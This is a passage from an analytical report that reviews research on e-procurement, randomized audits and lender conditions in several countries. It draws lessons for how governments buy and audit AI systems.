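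The systems changed who won contracts but did not bring in more bids. Better contractors account for between half and four-fifths of the improvement in road quality. Road contracts still went to the lowest bidder that met the technical requirements, so easier access to a tender can raise quality even when price decides the winner. However, the program had one set of road standards and independent inspectors to enforce them.

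Indonesian consulting contracts resemble AI purchases more closely, since the ministry shortlisted firms and then scored them on both quality and price. Online tendering lengthened the time from notice to award by 54 days. It also raised the share of contracts going to firms that had won one in 2004, the first year of the data, by 41 percentage points. Established firms from other provinces seem to have benefited most. If AI tenders worked the same way, they would probably favor large foreign vendors with long client lists, which might improve quality but would leave little room for new local firms.

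### Ukraine's ProZorro

Ukraine went further than India or Indonesia by making electronic auctions the default and publishing the data on every tender. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development credits the system with increasing the number of domestic companies bidding from 14,000 in 2014 to 140,000 in 2024 and saving the state more than $8.7 billion (*The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy*).

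Officials usually calculate savings from tendering as the gap between a buyer's own estimate and the final price, so a buyer can create a saving by inflating the estimate. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder, 2019) compares large, competitively tendered contracts from before and after the ProZorro reform. The gap grew by about 5 percentage points after the reform. However, the reform banned contracts above the estimate, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only contracts priced below the estimate in both periods. Buyers signed contracts five to six days sooner, but new legal time limits may explain part of that.

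The number of bidders did not clearly rise after adjusting for differences between buyers and types of goods. For repair services, the most common category, ProZorro was associated with fewer bids and slower contracts, though savings still rose. The average benefits may therefore not extend to a particular service, such as AI.

Kovalchuk and colleagues expected small effects because these contracts had already been competitive. The bigger change may have been that more purchases went to tender. The share of procurement value awarded competitively rose from 24.5 percent in 2015 to 70.3 percent in 2017, although the later figure includes many small contracts that the earlier records left out.

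*The Prozorro Impact* (Hrybanovskyi 2022) avoided the problem of inflated estimates by comparing the unit prices of 40 standard goods, such as office paper, sugar and diesel. Between September 2021 and October 2022, tendered prices were 5.2 percent lower than prices in purchases without competition. For six goods that buyers could order from Prozorro Market, the system's electronic catalog, the difference was 11.8 percent. The comparison accounted for quantity and date but not for later price increases, which Hrybanovskyi thought likely for large tenders. Buyers may also have skipped competition when they needed goods urgently during the war, and the urgency would have raised prices anyway.

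*Budgetary Rent Extraction in Public Investment* (Petlenko, 2025) found that stronger disclosure rules, automatic red flags and closer oversight reduced overpricing in road construction, housing and utilities. *Rating Government Procurement Markets* (Deryugina, Žaldokas and colleagues, 2025) compared five sectors in Ukraine and the EU. Four of Ukraine's sectors performed about as well as those in many other European countries, but its construction sector had more excess concentration than that of any other country studied.

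Competition is still thin. TI Ukraine's *Public Procurement 2025* reports that competitive purchases made up nearly 78 percent of contract value that year, but 61 percent of them drew fewer than two bids. In the large contracts of the earlier study, 56 percent had drawn exactly two bids, the legal minimum. Some of those second bidders may have bid only to satisfy the rule, although the war has also driven suppliers away.

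According to TI Ukraine's *Billions Outside Prozorro*, large direct awards made up about 6 percent of contracts but nearly 28 percent of their value over 14 months. Natural gas accounted for 43 percent of that money. A national AI system could easily end up in this group, as an expensive purchase from a supplier that officials say has no rival.

Publishing contract data lets outsiders check the procurement process. TI Ukraine has examined about 41,000 risky tenders since 2017 and sent about 37,000 appeals. Publication can also help cartels, because members can see whether a partner has broken an agreement to bid high (NBER, *Collusion in Public Procurement*). Where only a few AI vendors compete, a government could publish the winning price and test results immediately but delay publishing the losing bids.

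### The objection from quality, and three replies

Critics can argue that most of this evidence favors open tendering only for things that buyers can inspect. An engineer can measure the thickness of a road surface, but two bids for a fraud detector may contain the same promises whether or not the products work. Choosing the lower price then rewards the firm that spent least on its model. The law index does not resolve this objection, because it gives a country a higher score for awarding road contracts on price alone. It also covers many other rules, so the benefits of a higher score in weak states could come mainly from those, such as publishing tenders and limiting later changes.

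The objection is strong against lowest-price tendering, but a common reply is that an open tender can score quality as well as price. Ukraine's new procurement law, which parliament adopted on 27 May 2026, updates the rules on non-price criteria. Suppose quality counts for 60 percent and price for 40 percent, and the cheapest bid gets 100 for price while a bid twice as high gets 50. Firm A bids $2 million and gets 90 out of 100 for quality, while firm B bids $1 million and gets 60. Firm B wins, with 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76 against firm A's 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. If an evaluator raises A's quality mark by five points, A wins with 77.

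Marking bids on quality gives back to officials the discretion that seems to do most harm in weak states. A ministry can limit that discretion by basing the quality mark on a test. If it is buying a system to detect fraudulent claims, for example, it could give every bidder the same set of past claims that investigators have already checked, and award marks for the share of frauds each system finds while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of honest claims.

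A staged competition instead uses the test as a pass-or-fail stage. Any firm may enter, and the ministry tests the systems and buys the cheapest one that passes. India's road tenders already had technical and price stages, but officials could abuse the technical one. To address this, its online systems hid firms' names and prices from officials until the technical stage was over. An AI test could do the same by showing staff only the results of systems A, B and C. With 200 known frauds in the test, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points either way, so staff could easily distinguish a system that catches 90 percent from one that catches 60 percent.

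Old records cannot show whether clinic staff will use a system properly or whether it works on a slow connection. To find out, the ministry could pay two or three finalists the same fee to run their systems in different districts for a few months. Paying them lets smaller firms take part and reduces the temptation to accept one vendor's free pilot. In the earlier example of a locked-in claims system, full competition saved the state $30 million over ten years compared with a direct award at cost. Three pilots at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million, so they would be worth it if they raised the chance of such competition by more than 5 percentage points. The ministry would need to choose the districts at random, or a vendor might get the easiest ones.

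A school district buying a $50,000 chatbot could not afford any of this. A central agency could instead test products once and list those that pass in a catalog for small buyers to order from. Such a catalog can spread quickly. Prozorro Market handled 45 percent of Ukraine's competitive purchases in 2025. But TI Ukraine notes that firms cannot challenge catalog purchases before the competition authority, and that the state's procurement monitors do not cover them. With AI, the decision to list a product would matter more than any single order, so rejected firms would need a way to appeal.

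## Experiments: audits and officials' discretion

Contract records rarely show whether a reform caused an improvement, but an experiment can. When a lottery decides which officials face an audit, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap between them is probably an effect of the audit. Economists have used similar lotteries in Indonesia, Brazil and the Pakistani province of Punjab, and in Chile a secret scoring rule produced something close to one. The studies covered purchases ranging from gravel to school meals, but not AI.

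### Digging up village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national program financed by a World Bank loan. In 283 of the villages, officials learned after the award but before construction that the government's audit agency was certain to examine their project. In the other 325, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent. Olken randomly assigned audits to whole subdistricts instead of single villages, because officials in neighboring villages talk to each other.

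To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes at random points in each finished road and measure the layers. His team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He defined "missing" spending as the difference between what the village reported spending and what the road should have cost. Some sand blows off trucks even when nobody steals, so he built four short test roads with known quantities of materials and measured how much disappeared. Villagers did not know about the digging until the surveyors arrived.

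Missing spending was 27.7 percent in the villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2 percent in those certain of an audit. If audits had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance about 6 times in 100. The evidence is stronger when culverts and retaining walls are included (29.1 against 19.9 percent). Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterward, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than any correction the auditors ordered. The audits cost $335 per village and prevented $468 in missing spending.

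Officials stole by overstating the quantities of materials used, not their prices. The price of gravel is easy to check, but measuring how much went into a road requires digging into it.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. They found that 38 percent of the villages had not followed the tendering rules and 17 percent lacked receipts. Findings like these seldom prove theft, and prosecutors rarely charged village officials. But the auditors read their results aloud at a public meeting, and the effect was greatest where the village head faced an election within two years, with missing spending falling to about 6 percent in those villages.

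Olken also compared the auditors' marks with his own measurements. Villages with better marks for paperwork had less missing spending, but the marks for the physical condition of the road did not predict it. Auditors apparently learned less about theft from looking at a road than from reading the files, and measuring the amount required digging into the road.

Favoritism in hiring may have offset some of the gain from the audits. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the average household's chance was 30 percent. The auditors did not check who worked. The project heads may have hired relatives because they wanted workers they trusted, but Olken leans toward nepotism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs.

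He also tested monitoring by villagers. Hundreds of written invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. Workers had a personal reason to fight for their own pay, but each villager would gain only a little from a thicker road. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools, rather than neighborhood heads, handed them out. The heads seem to have given them to people who liked the project.

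Families billed by an algorithm, like the workers, have money at stake. But unlike a worker, who knows whether the village paid him, a family usually cannot tell what income a model has assigned to it. Public meetings about a welfare algorithm would probably achieve little until the government tells each family its own result.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. By early 2015 the audits had reached 1,949 municipalities, 272 of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities audited for the first time with those that had been audited before, within the same lottery rounds.

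Earlier audits reduced the number of corrupt acts by 7.9 percent. This understates the effect of the whole program, because municipalities audited for the first time also knew that they might be selected. News of audits also reached neighboring municipalities. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor was associated with 7.5 percent less corruption, but there was no such effect in those without local media.

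Mismanagement, such as badly completed forms or poorly stored medicine, did not fall. If incompetence causes most bad AI contracts, as it seems to have caused most of the waste in Italian purchasing, audits of this kind would not address most of the problem.

An audit also made later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, about 20 percent more likely. Avis and his co-authors fitted a model to the data in which mayors weigh stolen money against the risk of prosecution and of losing elections. The model attributes 72 percent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but this fear plausibly mattered most, since Brazilian prosecutors and police use the audit reports to build cases.

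Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, designed an experiment with the same agency. In May 2009 the comptroller picked 120 municipalities at random and announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Their annual audit risk rose to 25 percent, against about 5 percent elsewhere. These municipalities ran procurement, health clinics and cash transfers, so the researchers could see which activities responded to the higher risk.

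| Activity | Under normal audit risk | When the risk rose to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 32% of purchases showed evidence of corruption | About 15 points lower |
| Health clinics | About 50% of households got a health worker's visit less than once a month | No detectable change |
| Cash transfers | 14% of households received the wrong amount for their income | No detectable change |

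The clinic estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of 20 points in either direction, but Zamboni and Litschig explain the pattern convincingly. Procurement officers must document every step, so an audit produces evidence that a court can use, and fraud can lead to prison. A health worker can dispute a complaint about missed visits, and the worst punishment is losing the job. Cheating on cash transfers was already uncommon, probably because neighbors and program staff can see how many children a family has.

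Procurement improved mostly in purchases made through procedures that restrict competition, where evidence of corruption fell by about 19 percentage points from 37 percent. In open auctions, it started at 20 percent and barely changed.

The researchers found a similar fall in corruption when they counted only irregularities that are hard to conceal, such as choosing a procedure too restrictive for the size of the purchase. This suggests that officials had not simply learned to hide corruption better. Some corruption may have shifted to purchases made with state or local money, or in later years, which the researchers could not check. The extra audits cost about $1.2 million and would have saved about $6 million even if only a tenth of the money in corrupt deals was wasted.

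### Chile: how a checklist discouraged tenders

In 2011 and 2012, Chile's comptroller gave each public body a secret importance score and divided the scores into bands. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it, but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares what the two groups bought afterward.

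The share of spending that went through open tenders was 7 to 9 percentage points lower in bodies just above the cutoff than in those just below it, and the share that went through direct awards was 6 to 8 points higher. Only some of the bodies above the cutoff had been audited because of their score, so the effect of an audit must be several times larger, although the data are too noisy for a reliable estimate. More than half of the extra direct awards were justified as emergencies, which officials can create by delaying a purchase until it is urgent.

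Most of the lost tenders would have drawn more than three bidders, and the direct awards that replaced them needed only one quote. More contracts went to firms that had already sold to the same body. Prices also seem to have risen, though the researchers could compare them for only some products.

The comptroller's leadership was surprised, because the government had been promoting tenders. The explanation was the audit protocol, which contained 53 possible checks for tenders and between 4 and 7 for direct awards. If each check has a 2 percent chance of finding a mistake, a tender produces about 1.1 findings on average (53 × 0.02) and a direct award at most 0.14 (7 × 0.02). An honest officer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore choose the direct award.

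The comptroller ran extra audits in 2015 to see what happened in practice. Across 105 contracts, auditors made more than twice as many checks on tenders as on comparable direct awards and found twice as many infractions. The gap in checks was narrower than in the protocol, partly because auditors check delivery in much the same way for both.

Officers had reason to avoid infractions even though legal penalties were rare. In a survey, 73 percent of respondents said the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5 percent of the next year's income. They worried about their careers and reputations. Only 27 percent of the officers contacted replied, though those who did resembled the rest in experience and sex.

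The shift roughly halved in the second year, perhaps because the other bodies had by then heard what auditors look for. It occurred in a country that Transparency International ranked 20th least corrupt of 176, so it can happen without dishonest officials.

Brazil's municipalities did the opposite and made fewer restricted purchases when the audit risk rose. One likely reason is that Brazilian auditors look for the choice of a restrictive procedure, which is itself an offense that can lead to prison. In Chile, an officer could avoid most of the checks by not holding a tender.

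Gerardino and her co-authors suggest several changes to audits, none of which requires a larger audit office. Auditors could check a random sample of steps in each tender, so that both procedures face equal scrutiny. They could use the time saved to test whether the excuse for a direct award was true, or visit the heaviest users of direct awards more often.

### Punjab: less control, lower prices

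Auditors in Indonesia, Brazil and Chile looked mainly at what officials had already done. In Punjab, purchasing officers also needed a monitor's approval as they went along. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with the provincial government, involving 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The experiment moved some authority from the monitors to the officers and introduced bonuses for good performance.

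Greater autonomy alone cut prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect except where the monitor did not delay approvals. Bandiera and colleagues report, based on officers' time records, that autonomy led officers to spend more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where the monitor had been causing delays.

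An earlier draft of the study (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a simple model. An officer with discretion can use private knowledge of the market but can also steal. A monitor can prevent the theft but also has private interests, and nobody watches the monitor. Taking power from the officer helps only if the monitor's aims are closer to the public's than the officer's are.

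This result is compatible with the finding of Bosio and colleagues that strict laws go with better outcomes in countries with less capacity, although the two seem to conflict. Their model compares an official's discretion with a rule that works automatically. The officers in Punjab instead needed approval from someone who could choose when to give it, and a rule of that kind gives power to the approver.

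In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, the researchers conclude that checks before a purchase are "probably doing more harm than good" in many places. They recommend giving officers more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterward. They also warn that greater freedom might eventually attract dishonest people to the job, an effect that an experiment with existing officers cannot detect.

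### Why audits worked in some places and backfired in others

| Place | Who checks, and when | What the official risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | National audit agency, mainly after construction | Public exposure, repayment, a lost election | Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% |
| Brazil | Federal comptroller, after the purchase | Prosecution, loss of office | Purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 points |
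| Chile | National comptroller, after the purchase | Damage to career and reputation | Spending through open tenders fell by 7 to 9 points |
| Punjab | Monitor, before approval | Delay | Prices fell by 9% when officers gained authority |

Officials respond to what auditors check, which is not always what the government wants. In Java, audits improved the quantities of gravel used, but more jobs went to officials' relatives. In Chile, purchasing officers moved away from the procedure with the most checks. Checking paperwork is still useful where officials must document every step of a purchase, as in Brazil, where auditors read the files and also did field work.

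Detection without consequences seems to achieve little. Brazil's health workers faced the same rise in audit risk as its procurement officers but did not change their behavior. Consequences other than prison can work, however. Elections strengthened the effect of audits in Java, where prosecutions were rare, and embarrassment in front of a superior was enough to change behavior in Chile. Publishing audit results is therefore a cheap substitute for prosecution in a state with slow courts, provided voters or superiors care about the results.

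The auditor's independence also matters. Brazil's comptroller hires by competitive examination and pays well. It sends teams of ten or more from outside, who leave within about two weeks, so a mayor would have to bribe most of the team at short notice. Olken warns that his result comes from a single round of audits and that villages might learn to bribe auditors they met every year, so he suggests rotating them. Punjab's monitors, by contrast, had lasting power over the same officers.

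### From roads to models

Auditing an AI contract for fraud is similar to auditing a contract for school meals, so the Brazilian results should carry over well to fraud audits of AI contracts. A state with few AI contracts could reach a high audit risk at modest cost. If a government runs 40 AI systems and picks ten by lottery each year, each system has a 25 percent chance of being audited, the same risk that worked in Brazil. At about $50,000 per audit, as in Brazil, this would cost $500,000 a year.

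The Brazilian clinics are a better comparison for the separate question of whether the system works. Nobody there could prove that a health worker had neglected a village, and more audits changed nothing. A ministry that suspects its fraud detector misses half the frauds is in a similar position if the contract sets no error limit and nobody has kept the records. More audits would then probably make the contract award files tidier but leave the model unchanged.

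Olken avoided this problem by having engineers dig core samples from the roads. The equivalent for AI is to have people investigate a random sample of the system's decisions, each from scratch, though this differs in practice from an engineer's survey.

Ten holes were enough to audit one village road, but auditing a model takes many more samples. A model may work well in the capital and badly in the mountains, so each region or group needs its own sample. If the true error rate is about 20 percent, measuring it to within 5 points takes roughly 250 cases, or 2,000 for eight regions. At $15 per field visit, that would cost $30,000, less than one Brazilian audit.

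Auditors also need access to what they are auditing. Roads are in the open, but Olken still had to leave out a few villages that had since paved theirs and refused to let his engineers break the asphalt. An AI supplier can refuse far more easily when the model runs on its own servers. Even a cooperative supplier might send the auditors a better version than the one the ministry uses. Auditors can get around this by sampling decisions that the ministry has already acted on, as long as somebody stored them.

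Finally, auditors need skill, but less than the word "AI" suggests. They must draw a fair sample, keep the test cases secret from the supplier and calculate the error rates, which is ordinary survey work. An auditor can report that a model fails without knowing why, though explaining the failure takes a specialist. Journalists rebuilt Kenya's income model from a public survey without any of an auditor-general's legal powers.

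In Chile, awards justified by a sole supplier made up about 2.5 percent of spending below the cutoff and 1 to 2 percentage points more above it, although not every version of the estimate is statistically significant. Governments now writing rules for buying AI could see a similar shift. If a ministry must complete an impact assessment, a bias test and a public notice for every AI system it puts out to tender, but can award a contract directly with one letter stating that no other firm offers the product, officers are likely to claim that AI products are unique. The requirements should apply however the ministry acquires the system, including through free pilots, and auditors should first check the claim that there was no alternative.

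The case for giving purchasing officers more freedom is weaker for AI than it was in Punjab. Officers there could use what they knew about the market, and the researchers could confirm that quality had not dropped. An officer who has never bought a language model has little private knowledge to use. But the warning about monitors still applies. A national committee that must approve every AI purchase, and has no staff who can test one, would add delay and another opportunity for bribery. Requiring systems to reach a set score on the ministry's own data would control the purchase while leaving less discretion to both officers and the committee.

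### What audit institutions have done about AI

Supreme audit institutions have started to work on AI, but much of their joint activity concerns government readiness or the auditors' own tools. EUROSAI, the association of European audit institutions, published its *Parallel Audit on AI* in March 2026. Twelve national offices took part, including those of Albania, North Macedonia and Romania, and a team from Israel's office coordinated them. They examined how well prepared their governments were to introduce AI (SAI Israel, 2026). Preparedness includes legal and ethical questions that an auditor can settle from documents. This is a sensible place to start, but good rules don't guarantee that a government's AI models work well.

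The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) is the main channel for helping audit offices in developing countries build their capacity. IDI (2025) plans to continue supporting audits of AI in 2026, with special attention to small island states across most of its programs and tailored help for offices in difficult settings. IDI's *AI and Tech in Audit Challenge 2026 Announcement* (2026) describes a separate IDI competition that brings together 75 auditors and technology specialists to build AI tools for audit offices, mainly in developing countries.

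The competition is about using AI in audits, not about auditing AI systems. Using AI in audits was also one of the technical themes at the latest world congress of audit institutions, according to Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. The two tasks share some skills, and an auditor who has built a tool to spot odd invoices will understand error rates better than one who has not. But a tool that reads invoices faster would not have helped anyone measure the accuracy of Kenya's premiums.

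Audit bodies are short of skilled staff even for using AI in their own work, which is simpler than auditing other bodies' use of it. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, a working paper on selected countries and the European Union, found that audit bodies' own use of AI was at an early stage and listed scattered data and limited technical expertise among the obstacles. If audit offices in fairly rich countries lack specialists, those in poorer ones probably do too. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* that audit institutions must adapt both their staff and their technology to examine public bodies that use AI.

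Money for such audits is limited. Saudi Arabia's audit office has given $1 million a year since 2020 to support audit institutions in developing countries, and the fund had reached $7 million by 2026, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Q1 2026- INCOSAI XXV* (2026). One year's contribution would pay for about 20 audits at the price of the Brazilian audits, but it has to cover all kinds of needs, not only AI.

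National offices may have tested deployed models without any of these bodies publicizing it. Where offices have not tested them, sharing the work would be cheaper than training a team in every country. The European audit shows that a dozen offices can follow one plan coordinated by one of them. Poorer countries often buy from the same few suppliers, so a regional team of perhaps five statisticians could write one test for a product and repeat it in each country on local records. The national office would supply the legal power to demand those records and the staff to visit households. The team should answer to the audit offices rather than the ministries that bought the systems, and its members should rotate between countries, for the reason Olken gives about village auditors.

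## Studies of lenders' rules: do donor conditions work?

In many poorer countries, a regional team that tests AI systems would most likely get its funding from a lender or an aid agency. These funders can also attach conditions to the purchase itself, such as open competition or published contracts, even where a ministry's own auditors and courts are weak. The best evidence on whether such conditions work comes from the World Bank, which tightened its procurement rules in November 2003. That evidence covers goods and building works, with very little software.

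### What a lender can require

A ministry that borrows from the World Bank for a project runs its own tenders and signs the contracts, but it must follow the Bank's rules. The Bank judges how far it can trust the country to buy on its own, then sets a value threshold based on the risks of the sector, the agency and the type of tender. Above the threshold, Bank staff carry out a prior review, checking the documents at key stages from the call for tenders to the award decision. Below it, they check purchases only after the project ends. A national claims-processing system would almost certainly be above the threshold, and a school district's chatbot below it.

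The Bank conducts prior review while it can still refuse to pay. Kenya's auditors, by contrast, reported on the health platform after the ministry had signed the contract. A lender can also require a government to publish its contracts and audit its spending, and can ban a firm from every project the lender finances.

### The 2003 reform

The reform made borrowers advertise tenders electronically and use online procurement more. They also had to write procurement plans and get the Bank's approval before rejecting all bids, and bidders had to accept audits.

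Dávid-Barrett, Fazekas and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Corruption in Development Aid*, measured the effect by comparing how often tenders received only one bid under the old and new rules. The new rules applied only to projects approved after the start date, and Bank projects last 5.6 years on average, so ministries in the same country awarded similar contracts under both sets of rules for several years. This overlap helps separate the effect of the reform from other changes after 2003.

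The researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated the probability that each contract would fall under the new rules from features such as its value, sector and year, and how often the country's and the buyer's tenders had drawn only one bid before the reform. Then they paired contracts that had similar probabilities but were under different rules. The estimated effect is the average difference within the pairs.

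| Comparison | Contracts in each group | Single bids, old rules | Single bids, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 12,610 old, 5,778 new | 21.7% | 18.2% |
| Matched on value, sector, country and year | 5,358 | 22.1% | 17.9% |
| Matched on value, sector, year and earlier single bidding | 1,404 | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| As above, plus state capacity and party system | 1,375 | 22.8% | 18.5% |

The fall is about 4 percentage points with each method. In the third comparison, the margin of error runs from less than 1 point to nearly 7.

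Matching is weaker than a lottery because it balances only the features that researchers can measure. One gap is project age. A contract signed in 2007 under the old rules came from a project at least three years old, while one under the new rules came from a younger project. If ministries buy differently towards the end of a project, some of the 4 points could come from that difference.

The effect was concentrated in countries with low state capacity, which the researchers measured with a published index of how well a state taxes, keeps order and administers. In their regression, the reform changed the log-odds of a single bid by roughly

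−0.12 + 0.26 × capacity score.

The average score in the sample was −0.29, and Kenya's was about −0.42. If 22 percent of tenders in a country with Kenya's score drew one bid, the formula predicts that the reform would lower that share to about 18 percent. At a score of −1 the predicted share is about 16 percent, and at 0.47 the reform has no effect. This fits the finding of Bosio and colleagues that strict rules help most where capacity is low. The pattern may also come partly from closer supervision, because the Bank reviews more contracts in countries it trusts less.

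The researchers also expected party systems to matter. Where the same parties last for decades, leaders might restrain theft because they plan to stay, and voters know whom to blame. Single bidding was somewhat rarer in such countries, but the reform worked about equally well whether parties were strong or weak.

About 1 percent of the study's contracts were in the information and communication sector, though software for a hospital may have counted as health. The study also left out consultancy contracts, because rare skills can limit competition without any corruption. Many AI purchases would also require rare skills, so lenders' rules would probably reduce single bidding less for AI than for school furniture.

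### Did corruption fall or move?

The reform mainly targeted open tenders, so an official who wanted to favor a firm could still choose a closed procedure, such as a direct award or a request for a few quotes. David-Barrett and Fazekas (2020) examined whether officials did this in *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, using the same method on contracts awarded up to 2014.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
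|---|---|---|
| Contracts awarded by closed procedures | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Single bids in open tenders | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Single bids in closed procedures | 67.3% | 81.0% |
| Contracts won by repeat winners | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| Contracts signed within two weeks of the award | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Contracts won by foreign firms | 15.8% | 13.7% |

Open tenders improved greatly, but ministries used closed procedures more often, and those procedures became less competitive. The researchers also treat signing a contract quickly as a warning sign, because it leaves little time to settle terms that protect the buyer. They conclude the net benefit "may be nil".

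The study's figures on single bids are more encouraging. Out of 1,000 contracts under the old rules, about 171 would be single-bid open tenders and 49 would be single-bid closed procedures. Under the new rules, the numbers would be about 90 and 78. The increase in single-bid closed procedures offsets roughly a third of the improvement in open tenders, but the total still falls from about 220 to 168. The calculation is rough because the estimate for closed procedures is based on only 168 matched pairs.

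The argument that there was no net benefit therefore depends on the other warning signs, which are harder to interpret. Quick signing can indicate corruption, but efficient officials also sign contracts quickly. Foreign firms may have lost ground because online notices helped small domestic firms more, which would fit the fall in repeat winners. But the researchers had no data on what happened after signature, when a favored supplier can deliver less or obtain amendments, so some corruption may have moved to that stage without showing up in the figures.

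Some officials may have switched to closed procedures only to avoid paperwork, as those in Chile probably did, but the data do not record motives. Whatever the motive, a lender has to watch the exceptions as closely as the tenders. David-Barrett and Fazekas recommend pairing any rule on advertising with tighter control of unadvertised purchases.

For AI, the most important exception to competitive bidding is the claim that only one firm can supply the product. A lender could require the ministry to publish that claim with a description of what the system must do, and give other firms a month to say they could supply such a system. The claim could still be false if no firm replied, but a credible reply would stop the direct award before anyone signed the contract.

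### Banning firms: Bangladesh's identity cards

A lender can also punish a supplier without waiting for a criminal court. The World Bank did so after financing a national identity system in Bangladesh. That system resembles an AI purchase more than a road project does, because it involved biometric data and a database that the state could not easily replace.

In January 2015 the contract for the cards went to Oberthur Technologies, a French digital security company. The World Bank (2017) announced in November 2017 that it had banned Oberthur from its projects for two and a half years. The company had acknowledged making improper payments to a subcontractor and colluding to obtain and change the bid specifications, which narrowed the competition. The Bank said the penalty reflected the company's extensive cooperation.

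Tiger IT, a Bangladeshi firm, received a much longer ban. According to the World Bank's *Issuance of Sanctions Board Decision No. 118* (2019), the Bank's sanctions board found the firm liable for collusive, corrupt and obstructive practices and barred it for at least nine and a half years. It can return in October 2028 at the earliest. The board also barred one individual for at least six and a half years. The Daily Star reported that the board found both had solicited bribes for a Bangladeshi official.

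Tiger IT rejected the findings. In a statement reported in *TigerIT refutes World Bank allegations of irregularities in national smartcard project* (2019), it said that the Bank and its foreign consultants had prepared the specification, and that the Bank's Washington office had approved it and the tender results. The firm had a motive to shift the blame. But Oberthur admitted to tampering with the specification, so if the Bank did review the documents, it missed a rigged requirement. Reviewers who look for a missing advertisement or a short deadline may not be able to tell that a technical requirement suits only one product.

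The ban came more than four years after the award and did not restore the project. Bangladesh's Election Commission canceled the contract with Oberthur in 2017, citing "unprofessional acts" in supplying the cards. The Bank then withdrew, according to *World Bank sanctions TigerIT over Bangladesh's national smartcard project* (2019), and the commission continued with government money and a state-owned manufacturer, so the Bank's rules no longer applied.

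The ban also left Tiger IT in place. The firm was maintaining an identity database of more than 104 million people when the Bank banned it, according to The Daily Star. A state in that position may need the banned firm's help to replace it, as South Africa needed help from Cash Paymaster Services.

Under a 2010 agreement, other development banks can apply the World Bank's bans to their own projects, but governments spending their own money can ignore them. Bangladesh's road transport authority moved to cancel a contract with Tiger IT for 1.5 million smart driving licenses, according to The Business Standard's *BRTA to cancel contract with TigerIT*. Nepal renewed a contract with the firm despite knowing of the World Bank's ban on it (Nepali Times' *Embossed plate company involved in scam*).

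The World Bank still bans firms over digital projects. In June 2026 it banned Beximco Computers for ten months over a project to improve Bangladesh's digital government, according to The Financial Express' *WB imposes 10-month ban on Beximco Computers*. For a foreign AI company that sells to many poor countries, losing access to all development-bank money could cost far more than losing one contract. A firm that sells mainly to its own government, or through a new reseller for each deal, has less to fear. A lender could partly fix this by asking each bidder whose model it uses and extending a ban to the model's owner if the owner took part in the misconduct.

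### The IMF's pandemic promises

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and seldom finances particular purchases. During the pandemic it lent quickly to dozens of countries and asked many of them for promises about how they would account for the spending. Transparency International's *The IMF, COVID-19 and anti-corruption* found specific anti-corruption measures in 58 percent of the financing agreements. Audits were the most common, in 67 agreements, followed by promises about procurement in 56.

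According to the IMF's *Implementation of Governance Measures in Pandemic-Related Spending* (2023), which covers 73 countries, governments had kept most of these promises at least partly by June 2023. They had fully kept more than 70 percent of their promises to publish contracts and substantially kept about 20 percent. About 90 percent of countries had published an audit of their pandemic spending, up from about half in May 2022.

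The most novel promise was to publish the names of beneficial owners, the people who really control the companies that win contracts. Governments had kept only 20 percent of these promises in full by 2022, but 60 percent a year later. Many had to change their laws first. The Bahamas, which said its laws had prevented disclosure, still had not published its pandemic contracts or the owners of the winning companies by 2023.

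IMF staff based these judgments on information from the governments and measured each country against the wording of its own promise, so vague promises were easy to keep. Bolivia promised to follow "best practices" and publish contract documents regularly, which its website already did to some extent. The IMF acknowledges that the quality of audits and contract data varies widely.

Open Ownership's *Integrity in IMF COVID-19 financing* (2021), an outside check based on research in eleven countries between January and March 2021, found a similar pattern at an earlier stage. Most of the governments had published emergency contracts, but officials and campaigners often gave reasons other than the IMF's conditions, such as earlier reforms or pressure from local groups. In Nigeria, nobody had consulted the procurement agency about the promise it was supposed to keep. The researchers could not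 find the quarterly reports that Nepal had promised.

The IMF had more influence where a government had not already begun to act. In four countries, including Moldova and the Kyrgyz Republic, its demands led to new rules on beneficial owners, but the resulting data were poor. Afghan agencies uploaded scans of paper forms, and the owner field in Malawi and South Africa seemed to hold only the name of a single shareholder or director. The Kyrgyz procurement department had to do the extra work without money for staff or web developers.

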